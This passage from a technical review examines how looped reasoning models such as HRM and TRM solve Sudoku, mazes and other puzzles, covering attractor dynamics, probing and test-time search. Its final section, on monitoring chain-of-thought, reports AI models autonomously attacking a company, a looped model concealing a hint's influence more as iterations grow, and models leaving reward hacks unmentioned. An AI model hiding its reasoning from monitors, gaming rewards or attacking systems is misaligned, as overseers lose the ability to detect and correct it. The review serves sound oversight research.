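Extra iterations help HRM and TRM far more on Sudoku than on ARC, so most studies of their inner workings use Sudoku. After each outer step, researchers can decode a grid from the slow state (z_H in HRM, the answer y in TRM), but not from the fast state (z_L in HRM, z in TRM).

### A plateau, then a sudden solution

Ren and Liu measured HRM's error on Sudoku-Extreme after each outer step. The average error over the test puzzles fell smoothly, as it would if every step improved the answer a little. But on individual puzzles, the error dropped quickly at first, stayed at about the same level for many steps, and then fell to zero almost at once. On the puzzles HRM failed to solve, this final drop did not occur.

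A smooth average and sudden solutions are compatible. Suppose every grid has 20 wrong cells until the step at which the model solves it, and none afterwards. Then

average number of wrong cells after step t = 20 × (share of puzzles still unsolved after step t)

If the model solves a few more puzzles at each step, the average error falls gradually even if no single puzzle's error does. We therefore can't tell from an average over hundreds of puzzles whether the model improves its answers bit by bit.

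TRM also tends to reach its solution suddenly. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two released TRMs on 1,000 puzzles from one of the hardest collections in Sudoku-Extreme, for 512 outer steps instead of the usual 16. The version with attention had solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512. The version without attention went from 74.4% to 91.9%. When the attention version needed more than 16 steps, its median solution came at step 62. In 99.3% of these late solutions, the slow state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The median change was 24% of the state's size one step before the solution and 88% at the solving step, after which the state almost stopped changing. The model lost a solution in only 16 cases, and it found the solution again each time.

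Ren and Liu plotted the path of HRM's latent state along the two directions in which it varied most, and distinguished four kinds of run. In a "trivial success", the state reaches the solution within the first few steps and stays there. In a "non-trivial success", it stays near one point for many steps, then suddenly moves in a new direction and reaches the solution immediately. In a "trivial failure", it wanders or oscillates, while in a "non-trivial failure" it settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid. They don't report how common each kind is, although their explanation of HRM depends mostly on the two non-trivial ones.

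### Wrong answers that hold the model back

Ren and Liu took one puzzle that HRM solved only after stalling, and started the model from many points on a plane through its latent space. They found two attractors, one for the correct grid and one for a wrong grid. The model reached the solution in one or two steps when it started nearer the correct attractor, but when it started nearer the wrong one it stayed stuck, either permanently or for a widely varying number of steps.

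To see what might make a wrong grid attractive, they counted its conflicts:

conflicts = sum of max(0, n − 1) over every digit in every row, column and box

Here n is the number of times the digit appears in that row, column or box. A row with two 3s and three 7s adds 1 + 2 = 3 conflicts, and a correct grid has none. The wrong attractor was at a shallow local minimum of this count. On the straight line from there to the correct attractor, the number of conflicts rose slightly and then dropped to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at the wrong attractor. Ren and Liu think it is premature to say that HRM minimises this count.

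Researchers disagree about whether failed runs come to rest. Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, report that TRM's failed Sudoku runs level off at stable attractors with high error. But when Rodrigues and Kang followed HRM on 200 Sudokus, the slow state nearly stopped moving in the 93 solved runs and kept oscillating in the 107 failed ones. Krishna and colleagues found that unsolved TRM runs also kept moving, up to step 512. While a run was still unsolved, a disturbance one ten-thousandth the size of the state typically grew to a size comparable to the state's within 16 steps, whereas near an attracting fixed point it should have shrunk. These findings may still be compatible, because a state can stay within one region while nearby paths inside that region separate. Its error would then stay flat even though the state never settled.

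Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, explain long plateaus in a way that needs no permanent trap. They argue that slow runs pass close to saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. A loop on two numbers has a saddle at zero:

a ← 0.5 × a

b ← 1.5 × b

If a starts at 1 and b at 0.001, both are below 0.06 after ten iterations, and the loop seems to be settling at zero. But b keeps growing and passes 1 on the 18th iteration. If b starts at 0.000001 instead, it passes 1 on the 35th. The loop produces a long plateau and then a fast departure without comparing alternatives or testing anything, and a tiny difference in the starting value roughly doubles the length of the plateau.

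Lai and colleagues found that several recursive models are similarly sensitive to the starting state, more so on harder problems. When they decoded the states near the saddles, they got almost-correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes into a dead end. However, they tested TRM only on ARC, and their Sudoku results come from a different model, which Huang, Geng and Kolter introduced in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026). That model trains with random starting states and added noise, which may help it leave wrong answers more easily than HRM does.

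They also watched saddles form while a small looped transformer learned to solve eight equations in eight unknowns. Each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, so there were 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the state went to the nearest fixed point, and most fixed points were wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles, so the state moved past them, and the share of correct solutions rose abruptly. According to Ren and Liu, some wrong answers in HRM can still trap the state permanently.

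### Failing a puzzle with one empty cell

The most surprising failures Ren and Liu found were on very easy puzzles. They took complete Sudokus and blanked out a single row or cell. HRM often found the answer within a step or two and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. In rarer cases it never found the answer, even with one cell to fill. HRM can also change the given digits, because nothing in its design forces it to copy them into its output.

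A program that filled in forced cells could not fail this way, since a single empty cell has only one possible digit. HRM may have learned a procedure that works on grids like its training puzzles, which were all very hard, without learning the simple rule that would cover both easy and hard grids. On the hard test puzzles, it kept its correct answers.

Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training, in which each outer step learns separately. The model trains on nearly finished grids only when its own earlier steps produce them, which happens mostly late in training. Ren and Liu therefore made an easier copy of each training puzzle by revealing a random share of its empty cells. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. After this change, the model's latent states also followed almost identical paths on different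 puzzles with the same row blanked out, which suggests that the model relied more on general rules and less on the particular digits.

Most errors on hard puzzles remained, so instability on easy grids was only a small part of the problem. Instability matters more in mazes. Ren and Liu found that when HRM finds a correct route, it nearly always does so very early, and that it fails mainly by drifting away from a correct route.

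### What the slow and fast states carry

Rodrigues and Kang altered HRM's two states during a run to find out which one holds the solution. Without intervention, the released model got 81.8% of Sudoku cells right. Setting the slow state to zero at a single outer step lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at the first step and 26.0 at the last. Setting the fast state to zero lowered it by less than one point at every step they tested.

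Zeroing either state at every step lowered the score by the same 19.3 points, to 62.5%, so we can't tell from this test which state matters more. The drop does suggest how much the model gains from keeping its state. An unlooped transformer in the same study scored about 61%, close to the model's score after zeroing, and solved almost no complete puzzles.

Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when Rodrigues and Kang froze the slow state near the start of the run, but by only 2.0 points when they froze it from the fifth step on. Freezing the fast state made almost no difference. The slow state therefore seems to accumulate the solution, while the model can rebuild whatever it needs in the fast state.

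Rodrigues and Kang also moved the slow state between steps within a run on a single puzzle. Putting a late state into the third step raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while putting an earlier state into one of the last three steps lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They conclude that later states steadily improve on earlier ones. But a state moved from the sixteenth step to the third still has 13 steps to run, so it gets 29 steps of computation instead of 16. The results are mostly evidence that longer runs solve more Sudokus on average, which would be true of any of the methods discussed here.

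The most informative test copied the slow state from one puzzle into the run of another. Doing this at the fifth step lowered accuracy on the receiving puzzle from 78.3% to 17.7%, although the model still had most of its steps left. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, so little of the correct answer survived. The output moved towards the other puzzle's solution and overwrote some of the clues. Copying the fast state instead lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

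In Huginn, by contrast, the old answer faded within about two iterations after Wang and Reid switched the injected prompt. HRM also receives the current puzzle's clues at every step, but a slow state from another puzzle can override them for the rest of the run. That memory would last long enough to support a search over several outer steps, but a loop that only refines one grid would also need to remember that grid.

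### Mazes settle almost at once

HRM makes most of its progress on mazes before the second or third outer step. Rodrigues and Kang found that the share of outputs with a valid route rose from 24.7% to 88.7% in a single step, then levelled off near 93%. Krishna and colleagues found that TRM also solved most mazes in the first few steps, and that many of its answers marked wrong were valid alternative routes.

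The two states also have different roles here. Copying the fast state from another maze cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while copying the slow state had little effect until the last step, when it cut the share by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the fast state holds the route while the model is computing it, and that the slow state matters mainly for the output. But zeroing the fast state at any single step lowered the share by at most 4.5 points, so the model can apparently recover much more easily from a missing route than from a wrong one.

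### Readable conflicts that the model may not use

To test whether HRM keeps track of the Sudoku rules, Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to predict whether a cell's current digit conflicts with another digit in its row, column or box. Accuracy rose from about 74% after the first step to about 88% after the last. Both of HRM's states contained this information. A model that searches could use it to choose which guesses to withdraw.

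They then removed the direction each probe used from the state and let the model continue. This did no more harm than removing a random direction. But each state has 512 numbers per cell, so the same fact could be readable along many directions, and removing one might leave many copies. Probes trained from different random starting points did find noticeably different directions. The experiment shows that HRM doesn't depend on any one of these directions, but HRM might still use the information.

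The probes may all be detecting a general sign that something is wrong with a cell, or that the model is unsure of it, rather than specific rule violations. The probes for row, column and box violations pointed in nearly the same direction, and the probe for a correct digit pointed partly the opposite way.

Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each state with a few active features from a large set. They looked for features specific to conflicts or to cells where only one digit fits, and found none. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, about the same as removing 50 random ones. The useful information seems to be spread widely over the state, or else the autoencoder divides it up badly.

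### How far a change spreads

If a solver works out the consequences of a digit, changing that digit should affect other cells in its row, column and box. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how changes spread in HRM and TRM. They added random noise to one cell's vector, ran part of an outer step, and calculated

locality = (change within the cell's neighbourhood) / (change over all relevant cells)

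The table shows this share, in per cent, for changes within the slow state. "Chance" is the share expected if the change spread evenly.

| Puzzle | Neighbourhood | Chance | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | the cell and those next to it on the route | 2.6 | 37.3 | 58.0 |
| Sudoku | the cell's 3 × 3 box | 11.1 | 37.4 | 19.3 |
| ARC | the coloured object containing the cell | 38.4 (HRM), 31.4 (TRM) | 61.9 | 75.4 |

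In TRM's fast state, by contrast, only 3.2% of the change in a maze stayed nearby, barely more than chance. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's view of the slow state as the stored answer. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the slow state makes local changes, which repeated updates build up into a solution. They found that the states changed most sharply after the first step in mazes but over several steps in Sudoku.

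However, each neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell itself. The chance figure for Sudoku, 11.1%, is 9 cells out of 81. Noise that simply stayed in the disturbed cell would therefore count as a local effect. In a separate analysis of Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura left out the disturbed cell and grouped the others by whether they shared its row, column or box. The effects were close to chance in every group, in both models, so much of the apparent locality may come from the disturbed cell alone.

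This result doesn't support the idea that the models pass consequences along rows, columns and boxes. But random noise may not trigger the computation that a wrong digit would. When Miyanishi and Morimura instead calculated the effects of extremely small changes, those effects did follow the Sudoku structure. In HRM's fast state, about 25% of the effect fell on cells in the same column, compared with 7.5% expected by chance.

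### Guessing or refinement

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning. In their view, it converges to the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state, and most of its later steps make no progress. They built an ensemble that gives HRM several attempts at each puzzle and solves 96.9% of them. They argue that extra attempts would matter less to a system that reasoned deliberately. That argument is weak, because restarting with a different order of guesses also helps many backtracking programs when time is limited.

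Rodrigues and Kang instead describe HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement" on a solution specific to each puzzle. Their state-swapping experiments are good evidence that the solution is puzzle-specific. The evidence for steady refinement consists mainly of averages, which would look much the same if individual puzzles improved in sudden jumps. "Constraint-aware" is the least well supported part, because it relies on information that they could decode with probes, but their removal experiment did not show that the model uses it.

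The two accounts are closer than their names suggest. Ren and Liu take refinement to mean gradual improvement, but repeatedly correcting one working grid doesn't guarantee progress at every step. A model can revise the same few cells for a long time, get stuck near a wrong grid, and then find the one change that lets it correct the rest. That would be iterative refinement in the sense used so far, and it would produce Ren and Liu's plateaus. It would also explain why HRM's slow state matters so much, since that state contains the grid being revised. "Guessing" is a reasonable word for this if it means only that the model has no reliable way to choose its next grid.

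Efstathiou and Balwani propose a third description, an adaptive search through a landscape of attractors. They found that TRM reaches a tentative answer early, and its internal features then fall into nearly repeating patterns that mostly stabilise that answer. A failed run stays where it is instead of exploring further. Within a single run, this seems less like a search than their title suggests. The exploration comes mainly from the noise and repeated attempts they add from outside.

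### What a sudden solution is evidence of

A backtracking solver could produce a plateau followed by a jump if it spent a long time on a wrong guess and filled the grid quickly after withdrawing it. If TRM worked like this, puzzles that require more backtracking should take it longer. Krishna and colleagues compared TRM's solving times with the number of times the tdoku program backtracked on each puzzle. The rank correlation was −0.10 for the attention version, so TRM tended to solve puzzles slightly earlier when tdoku backtracked more on them. The puzzles TRM never solved had a median of 20 backtracks, compared with 27 for those it solved within 16 steps. This is fairly good evidence that TRM doesn't search the way tdoku does, though it could use another search method for which different puzzles are hard.

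Krishna and colleagues also added a backtracking search to a second attention TRM, which had failed 469 of the 1,000 puzzles after 16 steps. Every failed grid broke the rules of Sudoku. An ordinary program searched among the four digits the model ranked highest for each empty cell and solved 223 of the failed puzzles. Searching among only the top two or three digits helped very little. The model's output evidently contained useful alternatives that the model had not combined into a legal grid. But much of the improvement came from the program, which could solve a Sudoku without TRM if it were allowed all nine digits.

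The evidence better fits the idea that the state escapes from a region around a wrong answer. This would explain why the starting state matters so much, why the model can linger near one grid, and why solving times have so little to do with tdoku's difficulty ratings. But it doesn't explain why the state leaves. If the state leaves a grid because the grid contains conflicts, and stops at one that has none, the loop is generating candidates and testing them. That would count as internal search, even with no memory of earlier candidates. If the state just drifts away, as b does in the two-number loop, the loop is neither testing nor searching. Nobody has yet removed the conflicts from a lingering state to see whether it stays.

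A model may also reach a sudden solution without search or escape. In a hard Sudoku, one correct digit can force all the others, so a serial computation might make little visible progress until it finds that digit. The way researchers measure progress can also create a jump. *TACIT* (2026) describes a model that gradually transforms a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. Researchers could detect no part of the route for the first 68% of the process, and then most of it appeared within the next few per cent. This happened at the same moment in all 20 mazes tested. A search would take longer in some mazes than in others, so the jump probably reflects how the model draws its output. TRM's solving times vary far too much for that explanation, but TRM may still be making serial progress that isn't visible.

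No experiment on HRM or TRM has found a stored set of rejected candidates or a backtracking step. To backtrack, either model would have to mark some digits as guesses, keep or reconstruct the grid from before each guess, and avoid repeating failed guesses. Rodrigues and Kang probed for current digits, clues, errors and conflicts, but not for digits the model had already tried and rejected. Wang and colleagues' original pictures of changing Sudoku digits are still the most direct evidence for backtracking in HRM, but they don't show why any digit changed.

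## Running puzzle solvers from many starting points

Nobody has found HRM or TRM backtracking within a run, but a program outside the network can give the network more chances to solve a puzzle. The program can add depth by letting one run continue for more outer steps, or add breadth by starting several runs and choosing one of their answers. Five groups tried adding breadth in 2026, and all of them scored above 96% on Sudoku-Extreme.

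### Eight attempts on paper and in practice

Suppose that each run solves a puzzle with probability 0.5, that the runs are independent, and that a perfect checker picks a correct answer whenever one exists. Then

chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds = 1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996

so the system would solve 99.6% of puzzles. Real runs gain less, partly because puzzles differ. A model that solves half the puzzles on every run and the other half on none scores 50% with one run and 50% with eight. Runs of the same network also tend to share mistakes. And the system has to recognise the right answer. A few lines of code can check a Sudoku, but no such code exists for an ARC task with an unknown rule. The methods below mostly choose without a checker, even on puzzles where one would be easy to write.

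Running more steps can help if a run has not finished, as was the case for many of the hard Sudokus on which Krishna and colleagues let TRM continue to step 512.

Running a solver many times adds breadth only if the runs differ. HRM and TRM start from a fixed state and have no randomness at test time, so repeating a run gives the same answer.

### Relabelled puzzles and saved copies of the network

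Ren and Liu varied both the puzzle and the network. Swapping every 3 with every 7 in a Sudoku leaves an equivalent puzzle, and undoing the swap in its solution solves the original. HRM treats the digits as unrelated symbols, so it can follow a different path on the relabelled puzzle, even though its training included such copies. They also used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different times in the second half of training. They counted a run as a failure if its halting score never triggered a stop, and chose the answer by a vote among the other runs.

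The table shows percentage accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. The right-hand column is for the HRM that was also trained on partly solved copies of its puzzles.

| Runs at test time | Original training | With partly solved copies |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Nine relabelled puzzles | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Checkpoints and relabelling | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Relabelling adds 18 points but takes roughly nine times the computation. The full system, Augmented HRM, needs about 90 runs if every checkpoint tries every relabelled puzzle. The partly solved copies add 11.5 points to the full ensemble without extra computation at test time, so the number of runs alone doesn't explain the 96.9% score.

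Ren and Liu also tried disturbing the latent state directly. This occasionally let the model solve a puzzle it would otherwise have failed, but it usually disrupted the run, and they found no consistent way to make it work.

### Adding noise to a trained model

Adding noise to the latent state does help TRM. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise at every outer step, without retraining the network. They ran up to 100 noisy copies and returned the answer with the highest halting score, which estimates whether the answer is correct. TRM normally doesn't use this score at test time.

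On one puzzle that ordinary TRM failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs found the solution and 92 stayed near the same wrong answer. At that rate, at least one of five runs would succeed about a third of the time, and at least one of 25 runs about 88% of the time.

The next table gives results on 313 puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles on grids.

| Method | Outer steps per puzzle | Accuracy (%) |
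|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 16 | 81.2 |
| One long run | 1,600 | 83.4 |
| 100 noisy runs, answer chosen at random | 1,600 | 80.0 |
| 100 noisy runs, most common answer | 1,600 | 86.2 |
| 100 noisy runs, highest halting score | 1,600 | 94.6 |
| 100 noisy runs, perfect checker | 1,600 | 96.0 |
| Noisy runs one at a time until the score is high enough | 76 | 94.9 |

Running TRM many times with noise helps because the answers vary and a score usually identifies the correct ones. An answer chosen at random from these runs is slightly worse than TRM's ordinary answer. With early stopping, the method uses less than five times the computation of an ordinary run.

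On Sudoku-Extreme, 100 runs of 64 steps raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%, using 400 times the computation. A single long run does almost as well on these puzzles. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the same trained TRMs 6,400 outer steps per puzzle, either in one run or divided among noisy runs. The long run scored 98.1% and the noisy runs 98.3%. Splitting the steps among many runs still saves time, because the runs can proceed in parallel. In Sghaier and colleagues' tests on a single graphics processor, 100 short runs took 0.18 seconds, while one run of the same total length took 8 seconds.

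The halting score is much less reliable for choosing a correct run on mazes. At least one noisy run found a valid shortest route in 98.0% of the Maze-Hard mazes, but the run with the highest score was correct in only 91.3%, barely more than the 90.8% for ordinary TRM. A majority vote did better, at 93.2%.

Voting works poorly on another puzzle, N-Queens, in which the solver must add queens to a chessboard so that none attacks another. Many test boards have several solutions, so correct runs can give different answers, while failed runs often return the same unfilled board. On 16 × 16 boards, the most common of 20 answers was right 43.1% of the time, and the highest-scoring answer was right 75.5% of the time. A single run that used as much computation as all 20 combined was right 68.8% of the time.

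### Training a model to produce varied runs

Sghaier and colleagues chose the amount of noise by hand. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, trained a model called GRAM to set its own. Each update of the slow state computes an ordinary result u and then adds a random push ε:

z_H ← u + ε, where ε ~ Normal(μ(u), σ²(u))

One component of the network uses u to compute the mean μ and variance σ² of the push. During training, a second component that receives the correct answer supplies the pushes, and a penalty trains the first component to match it. At test time, only the first component is used, and a vote across runs determines the answer.

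On Sudoku-Extreme, GRAM scored 86.6% with one run of 16 outer steps, 93.6% with five runs and 96.1% with 20. An ordinary TRM scored 92.1% with one run of 320 steps, which took nearly the same computation as the 20 GRAM runs. With a larger budget, the single long run did better. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, one long TRM run scored 98.1%, while 100 GRAM runs of 64 steps scored 96.6%. Using a perfect checker to choose among the runs would have raised GRAM's score only to 97.5%, so for most of the puzzles GRAM failed, none of its runs ended with the solution.

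The learned direction of the push hardly matters on Sudoku, where a version with μ fixed at zero scored 96.0%. On 8 × 8 N-Queens, however, removing the learned direction cut accuracy from 100% to 62.1%. With the full method, 20 runs found on average 89.7% of a board's valid solutions. GRAM can therefore produce several answers to one problem, but it does so across separate runs.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* trains a model from random starting states and adds a little noise at each update, which is meant to turn correct answers into attractors that the model can reach from many starting states. At test time, the model runs from several random states and returns the answer from the run whose state changed least over its last few iterations. It scored 86.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with one run of 16 outer steps, 93.0% with one run of 64 steps, and 99.8% with 128 runs of 64 steps each.

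The last few points of accuracy take much more computation. On a smaller set of Sudokus, with early stopping, single runs averaged 59 steps and scored 95.3%. Allowing up to 128 runs per puzzle raised the score to 97.4% but took an average of 1,401 steps, about 24 times as many.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* also explains when new starts or more steps should help. If there is both a right attractor and a wrong one, a new start may reach the right one, while more steps from the old start probably won't. If the state is already heading for the right attractor, more steps let it get there. If every attractor gives a wrong answer, neither new starts nor more steps help.

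The paper also reports a gain on mazes with a single shortest route, from 44.9% for a TRM-style baseline to 82.2% with the new training. But Shi and colleagues trained three TRMs on the same mazes with the official settings, and all scored at least 99.8% after the walls and endpoints were copied back into their answers. Much of the reported gain may come from a weak baseline.

### Writing guesses into the puzzle

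Shi and colleagues' input-conditioned search changes the puzzle while keeping the network and its starting state fixed. If an ordinary TRM run ends with a low halting score, a program looks for cells where the model's two highest-scoring digits are nearly tied. It writes an alternative digit into one of these cells as if it were a clue, then restarts the model for 16 outer steps.

The program tries several such guesses. It prefers runs whose output agrees with the guess and the original clues, and uses the halting score to break ties. It keeps up to three guesses, adds another digit to each, and continues until it accepts an answer based on the halting score or has tried 24 combinations. If none succeeds, it tries relabelled and rearranged versions of the puzzle, much as Ren and Liu did.

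The table shows their comparison without a checker, as percentages. Nurikabe and Tapa are puzzles in which the solver shades cells to satisfy number clues. Their test sets have only 115 and 65 puzzles, respectively, so small differences on them mean little.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Nurikabe | Tapa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, ordinary run | 86.0 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 72.8 |
| TRM, one run of 6,400 steps | 98.1 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 67.7 |
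| TRM with noise | 98.3 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 74.9 |
| GRAM, majority vote | 96.6 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 43.1 |
| *Equilibrium Reasoners* | 98.8 | 87.4 | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| Input-conditioned search | 99.7 | 99.1 | 88.4 | 86.7 |

The long TRM run does worse than the ordinary one on three of the four puzzles. It returns the answer with the highest halting score from any of its 6,400 steps, so a wrong answer has many chances to get the top score. With a perfect checker, the long run scores 91.6% on mazes, the same as the ordinary run.

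Input-conditioned search used an average of about 60 outer steps per Sudoku, roughly a hundredth as many as the noisy runs. Much of this difference comes from stopping early, which the noisy runs in this comparison did not do. A single TRM run that also stops early is a fairer baseline, and input-conditioned search made 92% fewer errors than that baseline with about the same computation.

The guesses may matter less than the method's name suggests. One TRM scored 98.8% with relabelled and rearranged puzzles alone, 99.75% with guesses alone, and 99.8% with both. Choosing the cells at random made almost no difference, but choosing the digits at random as well lowered the score by a full percentage point, so the model's second choices evidently contain useful information.

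A correct guess also helps much more when the solver restarts from the beginning. Shi and colleagues took 239 Sudokus on which TRM had settled on a wrong grid, and added one digit to the puzzle in each trial. When the added digit was correct, restarting solved the puzzle in 445 of 602 trials, while continuing from the old state never solved it.

### Runs that stop at a wrong answer

Choosing the run that has settled most assumes that settled answers tend to be right. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues showed that a run can be right or wrong whether it stops, cycles or keeps moving. Two of their Sudoku runs came almost completely to rest, one at the solution and one at a wrong grid. The wrong grid obeyed the row, column and box rules but changed one of the puzzle's given digits, so it was a solution to a different puzzle. A Tapa run cycled through seven states and ended on a wrong answer,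 while a run on Light-Up, a puzzle about placing lamps, cycled through three and ended on a correct one. A Nurikabe run gave a correct answer while its state kept changing without repeating.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each case is, but there are counts of the failures for Sudoku. One TRM still failed 4,320 puzzles after a very large number of steps. Its state had nearly stopped changing on 239 of them and was still changing irregularly on 4,073. The 239 nearly fixed states were very hard to leave. Shi and colleagues added noise to each one, in some trials as large as the state itself, and no run reached a solution in the next 64 steps.

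On Sudoku, a state that has nearly stopped changing is still useful evidence that TRM has solved the puzzle. Krishna and colleagues found that at step 16, TRM's fast state typically changed by 2.5% per step on puzzles it had already solved and by 76% on those it would solve later. But the changes were also large on puzzles it never solved, so we can't tell from continued movement whether a run will succeed.

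Some of the movement may be necessary. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studies oscillations that delay settling. Suppose one part of the state changes sign and shrinks by 10% at every iteration, while another part halves. The halving part falls below 1% of its starting size after 7 iterations, but the oscillating part takes 44. If the oscillation feeds into the other part, both settle slowly.

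Park and Rusch found slow oscillations of this kind near solutions in HRM and in a model designed to settle at fixed points. In the fixed-point model, removing the oscillation once the state was close to a solution made the model settle sooner without changing the answer. Removing it before the answer had stabilised reduced accuracy. Selecting runs that stop moving early could therefore discard some that are still progressing toward a solution.

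*Equilibrium Reasoners* makes the narrower claim that convergence is a learned signal, reliable only after suitable training. In an ordinary TRM, choosing the run that has converged most can do worse than taking a majority vote.

### Search within a run and search across runs

The large gains from restarts suggest that a single run explores too little. A run that tried alternatives and rejected the bad ones should depend less on its starting state. In Sghaier and colleagues' tests with 25 runs, noise at the start alone gave 89.6%, close to the 91.8% from noise at every step, while noise in only the second half of the run gave 85.6%. Shi and colleagues found that, on Sudokus TRM had failed, noise became much less effective after only two outer steps. A run seems to settle early into a region of its latent space and then have trouble leaving it.

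The long Sudoku runs are evidence against the strongest version of this view. A single TRM run eventually solves nearly as many Sudokus as the noisy runs do with the same computation, so it can move on from many wrong answers without outside help. We can't tell from accuracy whether it tests those answers before abandoning them.

The runs generate candidate solutions and a score selects one, so together they form a search procedure. Like voting on ARC tasks, this isn't internal search, because the selection happens outside the network. It is much easier to study than internal search because researchers can list the candidates, read their scores, and measure generation and selection separately. On mazes, noisy TRM usually generates a valid route but often fails to select it, whereas GRAM's remaining failures on Sudoku come mostly from not generating a correct solution.

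In input-conditioned search, ordinary code generates the guesses and selects which to keep, while the network only fills in the grid. So although the method resembles the backtracking solver from the first section, its success is not evidence that TRM backtracks internally.

Generating and testing are not completely separate, though. The same network computes the halting score and the answer from the same slow state, so that state already contains an estimate of whether the grid is right. If the loop used this estimate to decide when to abandon a grid, a single run would be searching. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes a model with a score built into the loop, where each iteration moves the state downhill on a learned energy function. This still only refines one state unless the model also compares alternatives.

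Sghaier and colleagues tried something similar with TRM's halting score. After each outer step, they pushed the state in the direction that would raise the score and added noise. These runs did no better than runs with noise alone, so the score didn't help to find answers, although it did help to choose among finished ones.

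## Reading and monitoring reasoning that leaves no text

Developers check on AI agents partly by reading the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*). If those models had done more of their reasoning in a loop, investigators would have had less text to read.

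### Why written reasoning can be monitored

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reading a model's written reasoning can work. First, models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, though training could remove this habit. Second, models have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks. Within one run of an ordinary transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. A calculation with more dependent steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text.

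A loop weakens the second reason, because it feeds the last layer's output back to the first layer without producing any text. Korbak and colleagues warn that models which reason this way "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with such an architecture and document the decision if they release the model, but they don't call for a ban.

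They also admit the method has limits for ordinary models. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, harmless-looking text can accompany harmful reasoning inside the network, and future models may learn to hide their reasoning on purpose.

One reply, made in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, is that depth matters more than looping, because 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore proposes a way to calculate "opaque serial depth", Google DeepMind researchers' measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down. The remaining worry about loops is that a developer could increase the number of iterations later, which is much easier than adding layers. In Ouro, Parcae and the converted models, the benefit largely stopped near the trained number,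 so gaining from more iterations would probably take some further training.

### What the text leaves out

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured how often written reasoning reveals what determined an answer. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt includes the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A second language model then reads the chain of thought and flags it if it acknowledges relying on the guess. Some answers would have been right anyway, so the score allows for them:

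R = (accuracy with the guess − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the guess

score = (share of correct answers flagged) / R, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without it. Then R is 0.75, so at least three quarters of the correct answers depend on the guess. If the monitor flags 45% of the correct answers, the score is 0.6.

When not told to hide the guess, six unlooped models averaged 67% to 77%, so their text often left out something that had changed the answer. The looped Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81%. The models differ in their training data and in many other ways, but this comparison does not suggest that looping by itself makes written reasoning less complete.

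More iterations did have an effect in Ouro. Wang and colleagues told the 1.4B Thinking version to conceal the influence of the guess. When they raised the number of iterations from four to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering, but changed little on the other five tasks. In one logic example from an Ouro model, the text mentioned the guess 22 times at four iterations and never at eight.

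The extra iterations may have moved reasoning out of the text and into the loop. But Ouro was trained with four iterations, and running it for eight can change its behaviour in other ways. It might become better at obeying the instruction to conceal, or less likely to refer back to the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and the length of the text stayed about the same, but accuracy is a weak check here because the prompt contains the right answer.

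Training can also make text less informative without any change in architecture. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought, the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Some of this loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output, and monitoring improved in all three models whose text had earlier become less informative.

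### Eight looped models, one iteration at a time

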